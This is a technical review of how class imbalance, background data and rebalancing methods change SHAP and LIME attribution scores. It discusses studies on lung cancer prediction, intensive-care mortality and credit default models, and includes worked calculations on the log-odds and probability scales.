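Liu and colleagues argue that a natural background gives the rare class too low a baseline, which probably inflates SHAP values. In the constructed example, the average total score is +0.212 for deaths and −0.0205 for survivors with the natural background, and +0.116 and −0.116 with the balanced one. An analyst comparing what drives predictions in the two classes has good reason to prefer the balanced background, because prevalence no longer makes the average score for one class about ten times as large in magnitude as the other.

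But calling the larger score an overestimate assumes that the balanced background gives the correct one. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.30 is 0.212 above the ward average. A doctor who asks why this patient's risk is higher than usual needs the natural mix, because using a balanced background would mean comparing the patient with a ward where half the patients die.

*RelShap* (2026) supports the natural mix on more general grounds. It argues that the exact choice of reference data matters little as long as their distribution stays close to that of the training data, but that large departures can distort SHAP values. By that standard, the balanced background is the one that risks distortion. Yuan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the balancing study, likewise advise making the background representative of the complete dataset.

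Neither base value may match any real patient's score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets SHAP values as explanations of why the output differs from the average output, and points out that there may be no example with that average output. If most survivors score below 0.07 and most patients who died score above 0.25, few patients will score near 0.184 or 0.088.

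Several researchers therefore choose the background to suit a specific comparison. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) considers using training examples that the model assigns to a different class. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only harmless network traffic, so that the scores show how a record departs from normal activity. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background examples that resemble the anomaly being explained.

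Merrick and Taly show how much the choice of background data can matter, using a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. The applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio each had a SHAP value of 0.00 when the background was all applications, but values of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was only accepted applications. The number of recently opened accounts was the most important feature in both explanations, but an applicant who saw only the first would have concluded that the other three features did not matter.

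For the intensive-care model, the simplest solution is to calculate two sets of scores, one against survivors and one against deaths. Because SHAP values are averages over comparisons with individual background patients, the analyst can then combine the two sets in any proportion without running the model again. Weights of 0.912 for survivors and 0.088 for deaths give the natural background, and equal weights give the balanced one. For mean absolute scores, the analyst must combine each patient's signed scores before taking absolute values. The method does not work for versions of SHAP that fill in absent features based on the values of the present ones.

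Publishing both sets would show that the patient's lactate is high for a survivor but low for someone who died, which neither mixture shows alone. It is less certain that such detail helps the people who read explanations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight ways of defining an absent feature, one of which restricts the background to examples with chosen model outputs. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, none of the eight made decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, although explanations consistently made participants more confident.

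## Lung cancer prediction and the class mix in the training data

Changing the class mix in the training data, unlike changing the background, produces a different model. Its attribution scores may differ because it uses its inputs differently, or because it uses them in the same way but returns lower probabilities for the rare class. A study of lung cancer prediction by Rai and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these two causes apart on the probability scale.

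### The experiment

The data came from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of anonymised records from British general practices. Of about 1.4 million people followed between 2014 and 2020, 8,412 (0.6%) had lung cancer. Rai and colleagues predicted the diagnosis from 27 features, including age, smoking, earlier illnesses and recent symptoms. They set aside a fifth of the people for testing, which left 6,730 cancer cases for training.

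From these they built eight training sets of 13,460 people each, with fewer and fewer cancer cases:

| Share with lung cancer | Cancer cases | People without cancer per case |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 6,730 | 1 |
| 40% | 5,384 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 4,038 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2,692 | 4 |
| 10% | 1,346 | 9 |
| 5% | 673 | 19 |
| 1% | 135 | 99 |
| 0.6% (original) | 82 | 163 |

They trained three types of model on each set: a random forest, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They then used LIME and SHAP to explain every model's predictions for the same 100 test patients and listed the ten highest-scoring features for each patient.

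They compared each list with the balanced model's list in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of features that appear on both lists, divided by the number that appear on at least one. Rank agreement has the same denominator but counts only features in the same position on both lists.

Both measures fell as the cancer cases became fewer. At the original prevalence, every model's rank agreement with its balanced counterpart was below 10% for both LIME and SHAP. Rai and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 cancer patients and 100 people without cancer. They found the same trend in both groups, with no significant difference between them, and concluded that imbalance affects the explanations of both classes equally. A test on 100 people per group cannot establish that the effects are equal, but it gave no sign that the rare class is affected more.

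Predictive performance does not fully explain the disagreement. The AUCs of the neural network and XGBoost dropped when cancer cases made up 5% or less of the training data. The random forest's AUC stayed high throughout, but its rank agreement still fell below 10%.

### Agreement without a yardstick

Rank agreement is a very strict measure, so a value below 10% is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a new feature enters at the top of a ten-feature list and pushes the others down by one place. The old and new lists still share nine features, so their Jaccard similarity is 9/11, or 0.82, but their rank agreement is zero. Two random orderings of 27 features would have a rank agreement of about 2%.

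The lower places on such lists are also likely to be unstable in any model. Many of the 27 features record uncommon conditions, such as a history of thyroid cancer. These features probably score close to zero for most patients, so tiny differences determine which rank eighth, ninth or tenth.

Judging whether 10% is low requires knowing the agreement between two balanced models trained on different samples, which Rai and colleagues do not report. Their error bars show only how much agreement varied among the test patients, not how much it would vary if the models were trained again.

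Their significance tests do not fill this gap. The tests compare each model's similarity scores with those of the balanced reference, which are 1 for every patient because the reference is compared with itself. A second balanced model would also score below 1, and with 100 patients the difference would probably be statistically significant.

The data would have allowed a proper control. The balanced training set used only 6,730 of the 1,112,055 people without cancer who were available for training. Rai and colleagues could have drawn more than 160 separate groups of that size and trained a balanced model with each. These models would all share the same cancer cases, so a full control would resample the cases too.

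Another problem is that the training sets have a fixed size, so lowering the prevalence also reduces the number of cancer cases. The set with the original prevalence has only 82 cases, compared with 6,730 in the balanced set. Training on all 1,118,785 people would have combined the original prevalence with the full 6,730 cases. Without that comparison, the disagreement could come from the class mix or from the shortage of cases.

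### How prevalence enters the log-odds

The effect of prevalence on an ideal model follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a patient has a disease are the odds in the whole population multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which says how much more common the patient's features are among people with the disease than among people without it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With π as the prevalence:

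log-odds for a patient = ln(π/(1−π)) + ln(likelihood ratio)

Discarding people at random within each class changes the prevalence π but not the likelihood ratio, so every patient's log-odds shift by the same amount. When the prevalence falls from 50% to 0.6%, the shift is ln(0.006/0.994), or −5.11.

With the same background data, this constant shift changes only the base value, as noted for the simulated data. The constant cancels from every difference between average outputs, so the log-odds SHAP values do not change.

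The same shift has a large effect on the probability scale. The table assumes that each model's base value equals the prevalence in its training data, 0.50 or 0.006. The last column gives the gap from the log-odds of those base values.

| Risk, balanced model | Risk at 0.6% prevalence | Gap to base value, balanced | Gap to base value, 0.6% | Gap in log-odds, both models |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
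| 0.30 | 0.003 | −0.20 | −0.003 | −0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.014 | +0.20 | +0.008 | +0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.052 | +0.40 | +0.046 | +2.20 |
| 0.97 | 0.163 | +0.47 | +0.157 | +3.48 |

After the shift, the sum of the SHAP values must be 25 times smaller for a patient whose risk is 0.70 in the balanced model, but only 3 times smaller for a patient whose risk is 0.97.

The shift can change how the features rank. Suppose that being over 70 adds 2.0 to the log-odds and coughing up blood adds 1.2. For someone with neither feature, the balanced model's log-odds are −1.1. In the background data, half the people are over 70 and a tenth have coughed up blood, independently of age. The table gives the SHAP values for a patient with both features, calculated with the same background data for each model.

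| SHAP value | Balanced model | Model at 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Over 70, probability | +0.204 | +0.014 |
| Coughing up blood, probability | +0.183 | +0.023 |
| Over 70, log-odds | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Coughing up blood, log-odds | +1.08 | +1.08 |

The two models differ only by a constant, but on the probability scale, age ranks above coughing up blood in one and below it in the other. In the balanced model, coughing up blood raises an older patient's risk from 0.71 to 0.89, where the probability curve is flattening. In the model at 0.6% prevalence, it more than triples the risk, from 0.015 to 0.047.

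Class weighting, such as the weighted loss in the intensive-care case, has the same effect on an ideal model. In that case, the weights would raise every patient's log-odds by ln(0.92/0.08), or 2.44.

Real models follow this rule only approximately. A model trained on too few cases cannot estimate the likelihood ratio well. A model that is too simple for the data may also fit a different part of the data when the class mix changes. For example, if the true effect of age is curved, a logistic regression that treats it as a straight line will place that line differently when the mix changes. Both problems would change the scores in log-odds, and those changes would reflect real changes in the model.

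### What changed in the lung cancer models

Rai and colleagues illustrate their results with an XGBoost prediction for one lung cancer patient. When they replaced the balanced training data with data at the original prevalence, LIME's coefficient for age fell from 0.15 to 0.01. The SHAP value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05, and smoking dropped from second place to third.

Some of this shrinkage is inevitable because the SHAP values are on the probability scale. As Rai and colleagues note, the model trained on imbalanced data predicts a lower probability, which leaves a smaller total to divide among the features. A threefold drop is about what prevalence alone would produce for a patient with a risk of 0.97 in the balanced model. For a patient at 0.70, the smoking score should fall much further, to about 0.006.

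LIME's larger drop is not clear evidence that the model changed either. Many of LIME's altered copies of the patient may have an ordinary cancer risk. After the shift, their predicted probabilities are all close to zero and hardly differ, so LIME's coefficients can shrink more than the patient's SHAP values.

The paper also argues that a model trained on imbalanced data assigns most of the altered copies to the negative class, so LIME describes that class instead of the reasons for a positive prediction. But LIME normally fits probabilities, so in a two-class problem, explaining the negative class would only reverse the signs of the coefficients, as it does for SHAP. The low probabilities make the coefficients small without making them describe the wrong class.

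The paper's partial dependence plots are better evidence of a changed model. Each plot shows the average predicted probability when everyone is given the same value of one feature, across a range of values. The predicted risk rose steadily with age in the balanced XGBoost model but went up and down erratically in the one trained at the original prevalence. The neural network trained at the original prevalence gave the highest risk to former heavy smokers, while its balanced version gave current smokers a higher risk than former ones. The random forest's curves had much the same shape in both versions.

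Adding a constant to the log-odds cannot reverse the order of two predictions. If every person's predicted risk rises with age in the balanced model, it must also rise after a pure shift in prevalence. XGBoost and the neural network therefore probably learned something different, which would not be surprising with only 82 cancer cases.

Repeating the comparison in log-odds would remove the effect of scale. This is easy for XGBoost, where log-odds are TreeExplainer's default. Random forests are harder because they can return a probability of exactly zero, which makes the log-odds infinite. An analyst can set a minimum probability, but the choice affects the result, since a minimum of 0.001 corresponds to log-odds of −6.9 and 0.0001 to −9.2. If the explanations still disagreed more in log-odds than those of two balanced models, the training data would have changed how the model uses its inputs.

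### Whether rebalancing gives better attributions

Rai and colleagues chose a balanced model as the reference because most of the studies they looked at had balanced their data in some way. Balancing is common, but that does not make the balanced model's attributions correct. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of methods that create artificial rare-class examples, found 22,426 distinct records in its literature search and excluded 14,738 of them because they only applied existing resampling methods to a specific problem.

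Other researchers use the model trained on the original, imbalanced data as the baseline and treat the changes caused by balancing as the distortion. Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, compared models trained on real and simulated data before and after balancing. They found that variable importance and partial dependence both changed significantly, and warned that balancing can bias a model towards a balanced distribution. They suggested weighing the gain in performance against the change in the model's behaviour when choosing a balancing method.

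*Hyperparameter Sensitivity of SMOTE and its Effects on Model Explainability* (Holmin, 2026), a master's thesis from Lund University, took the same approach with XGBoost and 11 medical datasets. It measured the percentage change in mean absolute SHAP and LIME values after SMOTE. The amount of oversampling mattered most, and the changes were larger in more imbalanced datasets. Neither the number of neighbours used to create each artificial example nor added noise made a systematic difference.

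The log-odds formula predicts part of this pattern. Oversampling more, or balancing a dataset that was more imbalanced to begin with, moves the training prevalence further from its original value. Either would change LIME scores on the probability scale, even if the model used its features exactly as before. SHAP scores for XGBoost would change for this reason only if Holmin converted them from the default log-odds to probabilities.

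One line of research treats the balanced model as correct, the other treats the model trained without rebalancing as correct, and both find that the two differ. Whether rebalancing recovers the true attributions depends on what the scores are meant to describe. If they should describe what a particular model does, there is nothing to recover, because each model has its own correct scores. If they should describe how the features relate to the disease in the population, the correct answer has to come from outside the model.

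Simulated data can supply such an answer. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara used it to compare six strategies for handling imbalance, measuring errors in both the ranking and the size of SHAP scores. The supplementary results show that which strategy looks best depends on the measure. Kara compared the measures using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures put the six strategies in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

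Measures based on rankings mostly agreed with each other, with tau between 0.47 and 1. Their agreement with measures of absolute error in the scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. Six strategies form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.07 means that two measures put eight pairs in the same order and seven in the opposite order, which is hardly better than chance.

Cosine similarity helps explain why the rankings and the absolute errors disagree. It compares the relative sizes of the scores, regardless of their overall scale. In Kara's results, it agreed with the rankings (0.47 to 1.00) but not with the absolute errors (−0.20). This suggests that the absolute errors mostly reflect the overall scale of the scores, which a strategy can get wrong while keeping their proportions roughly right. An analyst's choice of strategy might therefore depend on whether they need the magnitudes of the scores or only the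 order of the features.

### Stability with artificial examples

Even without knowing the correct scores, one can check how much small errors in the data change a model's attribution scores. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, did this for models trained with and without SMOTE. They made 20 copies of each of 100 test examples, added random noise of about 3% to the numerical features of each copy, and calculated how much the SHAP values changed. Their index gives more weight to the top features. It is 1 if the SHAP values don't change and 0 if the changes are as large as the original values.

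The table shows the average index without SMOTE and then with it. LightGBM and CatBoost, like XGBoost, build their trees one after another.

| Dataset | Prevalence | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer losses | 26.5% | 0.954 → 0.955 | 0.848 → 0.858 | 0.879 → 0.821 | 0.903 → 0.870 |
| German credit | 30% | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.894 → 0.910 | 0.930 → 0.905 | 0.969 → 0.956 |
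| Staff departures | 16.1% | 0.936 → 0.772 | 0.808 → 0.761 | 0.936 → 0.700 | 0.961 → 0.867 |

SMOTE lowered stability in nine of the 12 comparisons, but the drop was large only for staff departures. That dataset has the lowest prevalence, so it needs the most artificial examples. After balancing, about 81% of the departures in the training data are artificial, compared with 57% of the bad credit risks. The dataset is also small, with fewer than 200 real departures for training, so low prevalence may not be the only reason for the large drop.

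Stable explanations can come from a poor model. A model that relied on a single feature unaffected by the noise would have perfectly stable explanations, however badly it predicted. Without SMOTE, the random forest for staff departures had a stability of 0.936 but an F1 score of only 0.172. F1, which is 1 for a perfect model, combines the share of actual departures the model identifies with the share of its predicted departures that are correct. With SMOTE, F1 rose to 0.333 while stability fell to 0.772.

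The noise may also be less realistic than intended. Văduva and colleagues wanted to imitate small reporting errors, such as an income that is wrong by a few percent, but they rescale the features before adding noise in proportion to each value. If the rescaling centres each feature on its average, as is usual, an income near the average gets almost no noise and an extreme one gets much more.

This kind of stability concerns small changes to the explained examples while the model stays fixed. It does not show whether a model trained on another sample of employees would have the same explanations.

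### The cost to calibration

The main objection to rebalancing concerns predicted risks, not attributions. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that rebalancing makes these risks too high without improving the model. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that undersampling inflates the estimated probability of lung cancer.

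Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for tumours in or near the ovaries, about 20% of which were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, SMOTE, or random oversampling, which duplicates rare-class examples. The AUC on the test data was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model.

The predicted risks, however, were very different. The calibration intercept is the constant added to a model's log-odds to correct its average prediction. It was 0.05 to 0.06 without balancing, close to the ideal value of 0, but between −1.32 and −1.50 with balancing. The training data had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so the formula for prevalence predicts almost the same value, ln(518/2,177) = −1.44.

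In a logistic regression, this constant is part of the intercept and does not affect SHAP values in log-odds. Balancing can therefore badly distort the predicted risks while barely changing the log-odds attributions.

Undersampling may also have caused a smaller error that does affect attributions. The calibration slope is the factor by which one should multiply the log-odds, and it is below 1 when predictions are too extreme. For standard logistic regression, the slope was 0.99 on the original data and 0.85 after undersampling, which left only 1,036 women for training. A slope of 0.85 implies the log-odds scores are about 18% too large overall, probably because of overfitting.

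Lowering the probability threshold improved cancer detection about as much as balancing the training data. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the unbalanced models found about 30% of the malignant tumours and the balanced ones 69% to 75%. With the threshold lowered to 0.192, the prevalence of malignancy in the training data, the unbalanced models found a similar share to the balanced ones.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and to several types of model, including neural networks and tree ensembles. After balancing, AUC fell by an average of 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

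The same problem appears in applied work. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* reports calibration intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91 and attributes them to aggressive correction for imbalance. With 9.1% deaths in the test data, the formula for a fully balanced training set gives an intercept of −2.30. The test set had only 13 deaths, so the reported intercepts are very uncertain.

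*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) partly supports resampling. Across 45 classification tasks, SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised F1 by an average of 0.076, while tuning the threshold alone raised it by 0.059. The combined gain was 0.170 for neural networks and 0.092 for random forests, but only 0.005 for logistic regression, the only model type that van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied. F1 can rise while AUC stays the same, because only F1 depends on the threshold. But if SMOTE helps a neural network learn better patterns, the network's attribution scores should change.

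### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

An analyst who trains on undersampled data can restore the original prevalence by adding ln(π/(1−π)) to the model's log-odds, where π is the true prevalence. For a balanced lung cancer model, this means subtracting 5.11. The adjustment corrects the average predicted risk but does not change the SHAP values on the log-odds scale.

This correction does not work for SMOTE. In the resampling study discussed earlier, Liu applied the equivalent probability formula to boosted tree models trained with SMOTE, and the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu suggests that SMOTE changes the distribution of features within the rare class as well as its prevalence, so correcting the prevalence alone is not enough.

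Another explanation is that there was little to correct, since SMOTE had raised the gap for these models only from about 0.082 to 0.089. Flexible tree models may separate many of the artificial examples from the real ones, so that predictions for real examples barely change. Subtracting the full constant would then make the predicted risks too low.

The alternative is to recalibrate the model on data kept out of training. Liu found that two common methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, made the gap smaller on average than in the untreated models. However, Andersen and colleagues report that in simulations by Carriero and colleagues, standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage from balancing.

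The two methods also affect attributions differently. Platt scaling, when applied to log-odds, multiplies them by one number and adds another, so every log-odds SHAP value is multiplied by the same factor and the order of the features stays the same. Isotonic regression passes the model's output through a step function, so patients with somewhat different risks can receive identical probabilities. A feature that only moves a patient within one step no longer changes the output, and its score may fall to zero even though the underlying model still uses it. With isotonic regression, it is safer to explain the log-odds from before recalibration and use the recalibrated probabilities only for decisions.

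## Loan defaults and frost forecasts: unstable explanations when events are rare

Credit researchers have measured how much explanations differ between models trained on different samples with the same class mix, which the lung cancer study did not do. Regulators increasingly expect banks to explain their lending models, and an applicant gains little from a list of reasons that changes whenever the bank retrains its model.

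Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, used random forests and XGBoost to study UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. As they reduced the share of defaulters in their datasets, LIME and SHAP explanations both became less stable. Two public credit datasets gave similar results. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended the test to logistic regression and neural networks.

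### The loan experiment

Ballegeer and colleagues took four public datasets and set aside 300 loans from each for testing, keeping the original default rate. They drew training sets from the remaining loans at eight default rates between 1% and 30%, with 25 sets at each rate. They trained a model on every set and used SHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for the same 300 test loans. An explanation is stable if the 25 versions of it agree.

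All training sets from one dataset have the same size, which is the number of available defaulters divided by 0.3. A set with a 30% default rate therefore contains every available defaulter. The table shows the resulting approximate numbers.

| Dataset | Loans | Original default rate | Size of each training set | Defaulters at 1% | Defaulters at 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Give Me Some Credit | 112,915 | 6.7% | 25,300 | 253 | 7,590 |
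| VUB Credit Scoring | 18,667 | 17.0% | 10,380 | 104 | 3,110 |
| Home Equity | 5,960 | 20.0% | 3,760 | 38 | 1,130 |
| South German Credit | 1,000 | 30.0% | 700 | 7 | 210 |

SHAP and LIME also took their reference data from these training sets, so a lower default rate changed the reference data as well as the model. Some of the variation between the 25 explanations may therefore come from the reference data.

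### Two measures of stability

The coefficient of variation measures how much a feature's score varies between retrainings, relative to its average:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

Ballegeer and colleagues calculate the coefficient of variation for each feature of a loan and then average over the features. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 have a coefficient of 0.33, and so do scores of 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008. If a low default rate only shrank all the scores by the same factor, the coefficient would not rise.

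However, converting log-odds to probabilities shrinks some scores more than others. Ballegeer and colleagues define a model's output as a number between 0 and 1, so their SHAP values are probably on the probability scale. Suppose a single feature accounts for a loan's whole SHAP total, and two retrained models place the loan 0.55 and 1.15 above the base value in log-odds. With a base value of 0.5, the SHAP values are 0.134 and 0.260, and their coefficient of variation is 0.32. With a base value of 0.01, they are 0.007 and 0.021, and the coefficient is 0.49. If the models instead place the loan the same distances below the base value, the coefficient falls from 0.32 to 0.24 as the base value drops from 0.5 to 0.01. A change in prevalence can therefore raise or lower the coefficient even if the models disagree by the same amount in log-odds.

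The coefficient can also become very large when positive and negative scores average close to zero. Suppose an important feature scores 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 in three retrainings, while a weak one scores −0.020, +0.003 and +0.020. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.02, but the coefficient is 0.07 for the important feature and about 20 for the weak one. The loan's average coefficient over the two features is therefore about 10, although the main reason for the prediction barely changed.

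Taking absolute values first would lower the weak feature's coefficient to about 0.7. It would also limit any feature's coefficient to about 5 over 25 retrainings, whereas the coefficient has no upper limit when scores are signed. Ballegeer and colleagues rank features by absolute value, but it is unclear from their formula for the coefficient whether the scores keep their signs.

Sequential rank agreement, a measure developed by Ekstrøm and colleagues, uses only the order of the features. Ballegeer and colleagues illustrate it with five features ranked by three models:

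| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance of the ranks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |

The analyst chooses a depth and averages the variances of all features that rank at or above that depth in at least one ranking. At depth 1, these features are C and D, and their average variance is 0.67. Depth 2 adds B and gives 0.78, and depth 5 includes every feature and gives 0.53. A higher value means less agreement, despite the measure's name. The paper's formula divides by the number of features twice, but its worked example uses this plain average.

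For the loans, Ballegeer and colleagues used a depth of 10 to ignore changes among unimportant features, but Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so the cut-off excludes none of them. The values also aren't comparable between datasets with different numbers of features, because random rankings would give an average of about 8 with ten features and 33 with 20.

*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) uses the same two measures and a third for individual explanations. It concludes that predictive performance alone is not enough to judge whether a credit model is reliable.

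### Results at different default rates

The coefficient of variation rose as defaults became rarer, for both SHAP and LIME in all four datasets. The increase was steepest at default rates below 5%. Ballegeer and colleagues report that the pattern held for all four types of model. LIME's coefficients were generally lower than SHAP's.

In Give Me Some Credit, the coefficient also rose when the default rate was 25% or more, so the most balanced training sets did not give the most stable explanations. One possible reason is that Ballegeer and colleagues tuned settings such as tree depth only once for each default rate and kept them for all 25 retrainings. If the tuning happened to choose deeper trees at one rate than at another, that alone could change the stability.

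Rankings also became less stable overall, but the trend was less consistent. In the VUB and South German data, disagreement between SHAP rankings did not rise steadily as the default rate fell. The coefficient of variation gives weak features as much weight as strong ones, so part of its increase may come from features that hardly affect the predictions.

The results show little about the rare class. Because the test loans keep the original default rate, only about 20 of the 300 in Give Me Some Credit ended in default. The published charts combine these with the other 280, so they mostly reflect explanations for borrowers who repaid. Separate charts for each class would address this, although an average over 20 defaulters would be imprecise.

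### Models that account for the cost of each loan

Ballegeer and colleagues focused mainly on cost-sensitive models, which try to minimise a bank's losses. They assumed a missed default costs 75% of the loan amount. Refusing a good borrower costs the lost profit, adjusted for what the bank would expect to gain or lose by lending the money to an average applicant instead. They trained a cost-sensitive version of each of the four model types.

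The coefficient of variation was higher for the cost-sensitive models at every default rate in every dataset, and it rose more sharply as defaults became rarer. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats the 300 loans as independent. Their explanations all come from the same 25 models, so an unlucky choice of settings would affect every loan.

Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that costs blur the relationship between features and defaults, leaving too little information for stable explanations when defaulters are scarce. The form of the loss function may be a simpler explanation. For a borrower with a true default risk p and a prediction s:

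expected cost = p(1−s) × cost of a missed default + (1−p)s × cost of a refusal

For any borrower, the expected cost is a straight line in the prediction s, so the cheapest prediction is always 0 or 1. If a missed default costs 7,500 and refusing a borrower who would have repaid costs 1,500, the cheapest prediction jumps from 0 to 1 when the true risk of default passes 1,500/9,000, or about 0.17. Two slightly different models can then give a borrower near this threshold almost opposite predictions, with very different SHAP values.

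This could also explain the sharper rise at low default rates. When 30% of the training loans default, a borrower passes the threshold even if their features are half as common among defaulters as among other borrowers. At 1%, the features must be about 20 times as common among defaulters. At that rate, the ideal model predicts 0 for almost everyone, and the small SHAP values that remain may mostly reflect noise.

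The models' performance at the original default rates is consistent with this explanation. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Model type | AUC, standard | AUC, cost-sensitive | Brier score, standard | Brier score, cost-sensitive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 0.837 | 0.803 | 0.102 | 0.202 |
| Logistic regression | 0.783 | 0.750 | 0.117 | 0.259 |
| Random forest | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
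| Neural network | 0.834 | 0.794 | 0.100 | 0.258 |

Predicting the dataset's average default rate for every borrower would produce a Brier score of 0.143. Three of the four cost-sensitive models do worse than this, as one would expect if their predictions are too close to 0 or 1. The exception is the random forest, which uses costs to choose its splits but does not minimise the expected cost directly. If extreme predictions cause the instability, the cost-sensitive forest should be about as stable as the standard one. The published charts don't show whether it is, because they average the four model types.

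### Fewer defaulters or a smaller share of them

As in the lung cancer study, the training sets have a fixed size, so a lower default rate also means fewer defaulters. In the South German data, a 1% default rate leaves only seven, and a model's explanations will depend heavily on which seven they are.

The default rate also determines how much the training sets overlap. At 30%, all 25 sets contain the same defaulters. At 15%, two sets share about half of their defaulters, and at 1% only about 3%. For a simple average over n defaulters drawn from N available ones, the variance between draws is proportional to:

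(1/n) × (1 − n/N)

This variance rises about 29-fold when the default rate falls from 15% to 1%. The smaller number of defaulters raises it 15-fold, and the smaller overlap almost doubles it again. At a 30% default rate, the variance is zero regardless of the number of defaulters. A trained model is not a simple average, but the comparison suggests that the experiment underestimates instability at high default rates.

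The problem is clearest in the South German data. At a 30% default rate, each training set contains all 700 remaining loans, so the 25 sets are identical. At 1%, each set needs 693 borrowers who repaid, but only 490 are available, so some must appear more than once.

Give Me Some Credit is large enough to vary the number of defaulters and the default rate independently. A training set with 1,000 defaulters could have a default rate of 30% (3,333 loans) or 1% (100,000 loans). With 250 defaulters, the same rates would require 833 or 25,000 loans. Comparing the four combinations would show whether the stability of explanations depends more on the number of defaulters or the default rate, although the total number of loans would also vary.

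*Model Behavior and Predictive Stability Under Severe Class Imbalance in High-Dimensional Classification* (2026) applies this kind of design to cell types. Its simulations, based on data from human lung cells, combine five rare-class proportions with four sample sizes. Random forests gradually got better at finding rare cells as the sample grew. A neural network improved fastest as both the sample and the rare class's share increased, while XGBoost was comparatively stable. Elastic net, a form of regularised regression, was erratic, and its detection rate did not improve steadily as the rare class became more common.

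The study measures predictions, not attribution scores. Models that change a lot between samples probably have unstable scores too, but stable predictions do not guarantee stable scores, because two models can make similar predictions using different features.

In their diabetes study, Ihalapathirana and colleagues measured how much each feature's mean absolute SHAP value varied across ten rounds of cross-validation. They did this for datasets of increasing size, in which the number of rare-class patients for training rose from 41 to 447 while their share stayed between about 7% and 8%. They repeated the measurement at each size after balancing the classes with SMOTE, which changes the prevalence without adding real patients. The top feature tended to keep its rank, but the ranking of the others changed with the amount of data.

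This design avoids the overlap problem, since any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their data, whatever the size of the dataset. But the smallest dataset had only seven rare-class patients for validation, compared with 91 in the largest, so some of the variation may come from which patients were explained. The variance of the scores also depends on their scale, and the balanced models tended to have larger scores. A coefficient of variation would have corrected for this.

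*A Statistical Theory of Overfitting for Imbalanced Classification* (2026) analyses linear classifiers trained with many features and few examples of one class. When such a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, it pushes every training example's score past a minimum, but the scores of new examples still follow a normal distribution. The paper uses this difference to explain why the rare class suffers more from overfitting.

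The evidence suggests that having few rare-class examples is a likely cause of unstable scores. This agrees with the simulated data in the notebook, where importance depended more on the number of examples in the class than on the class ratio. The rare class's share of the data may also have a separate effect. None of these studies holds the number of real rare-class examples constant while varying their share and compares the stability of attributions on a common scale.

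### Many models that fit almost equally well

In the simulation described earlier, the number of unstable feature pairs rose from 7 of 20 to all 20 as one class became rarer. *The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a more specific cause: a rare class allows many models to fit almost equally well while using different features. The simulated features had a correlation of 0.8 within each of their two groups. The paper generally calls a pair unstable if the order of its two features differs in more than 10% of comparisons between models.

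Such reversals happen easily in boosted trees. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information about default. The first tree may split on income because income predicts default slightly better in that tree's sample, which leaves less for the debt ratio to explain in later trees. With another random seed, the debt ratio may come first. Both models can predict equally well, and each set of scores correctly describes its own model.

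Two correlated features can keep a stable order if their importance clearly differs. In breast cancer data, two features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance changed order in only 2% of comparisons, while two with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance did so in 48%.

In the paper's formula, the chance that a retrained model reverses the order of a pair of features depends on the average gap between their scores, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across models. A ratio of 2 gives a chance of about 2%, and a ratio of 1 gives 16%, so doubling the variation between models can move a pair from well below the 10% threshold to well above it.

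The simulation shows that instability rises with imbalance but does not test the proposed cause. If imbalance mainly lets correlated features replace each other, the order of features from different groups should remain stable. If the shortage of rare-class examples makes all the scores noisier, that order should become unstable too. The simulation has 25 pairs of features from different groups, but the paper reports results only for the 20 pairs within groups.

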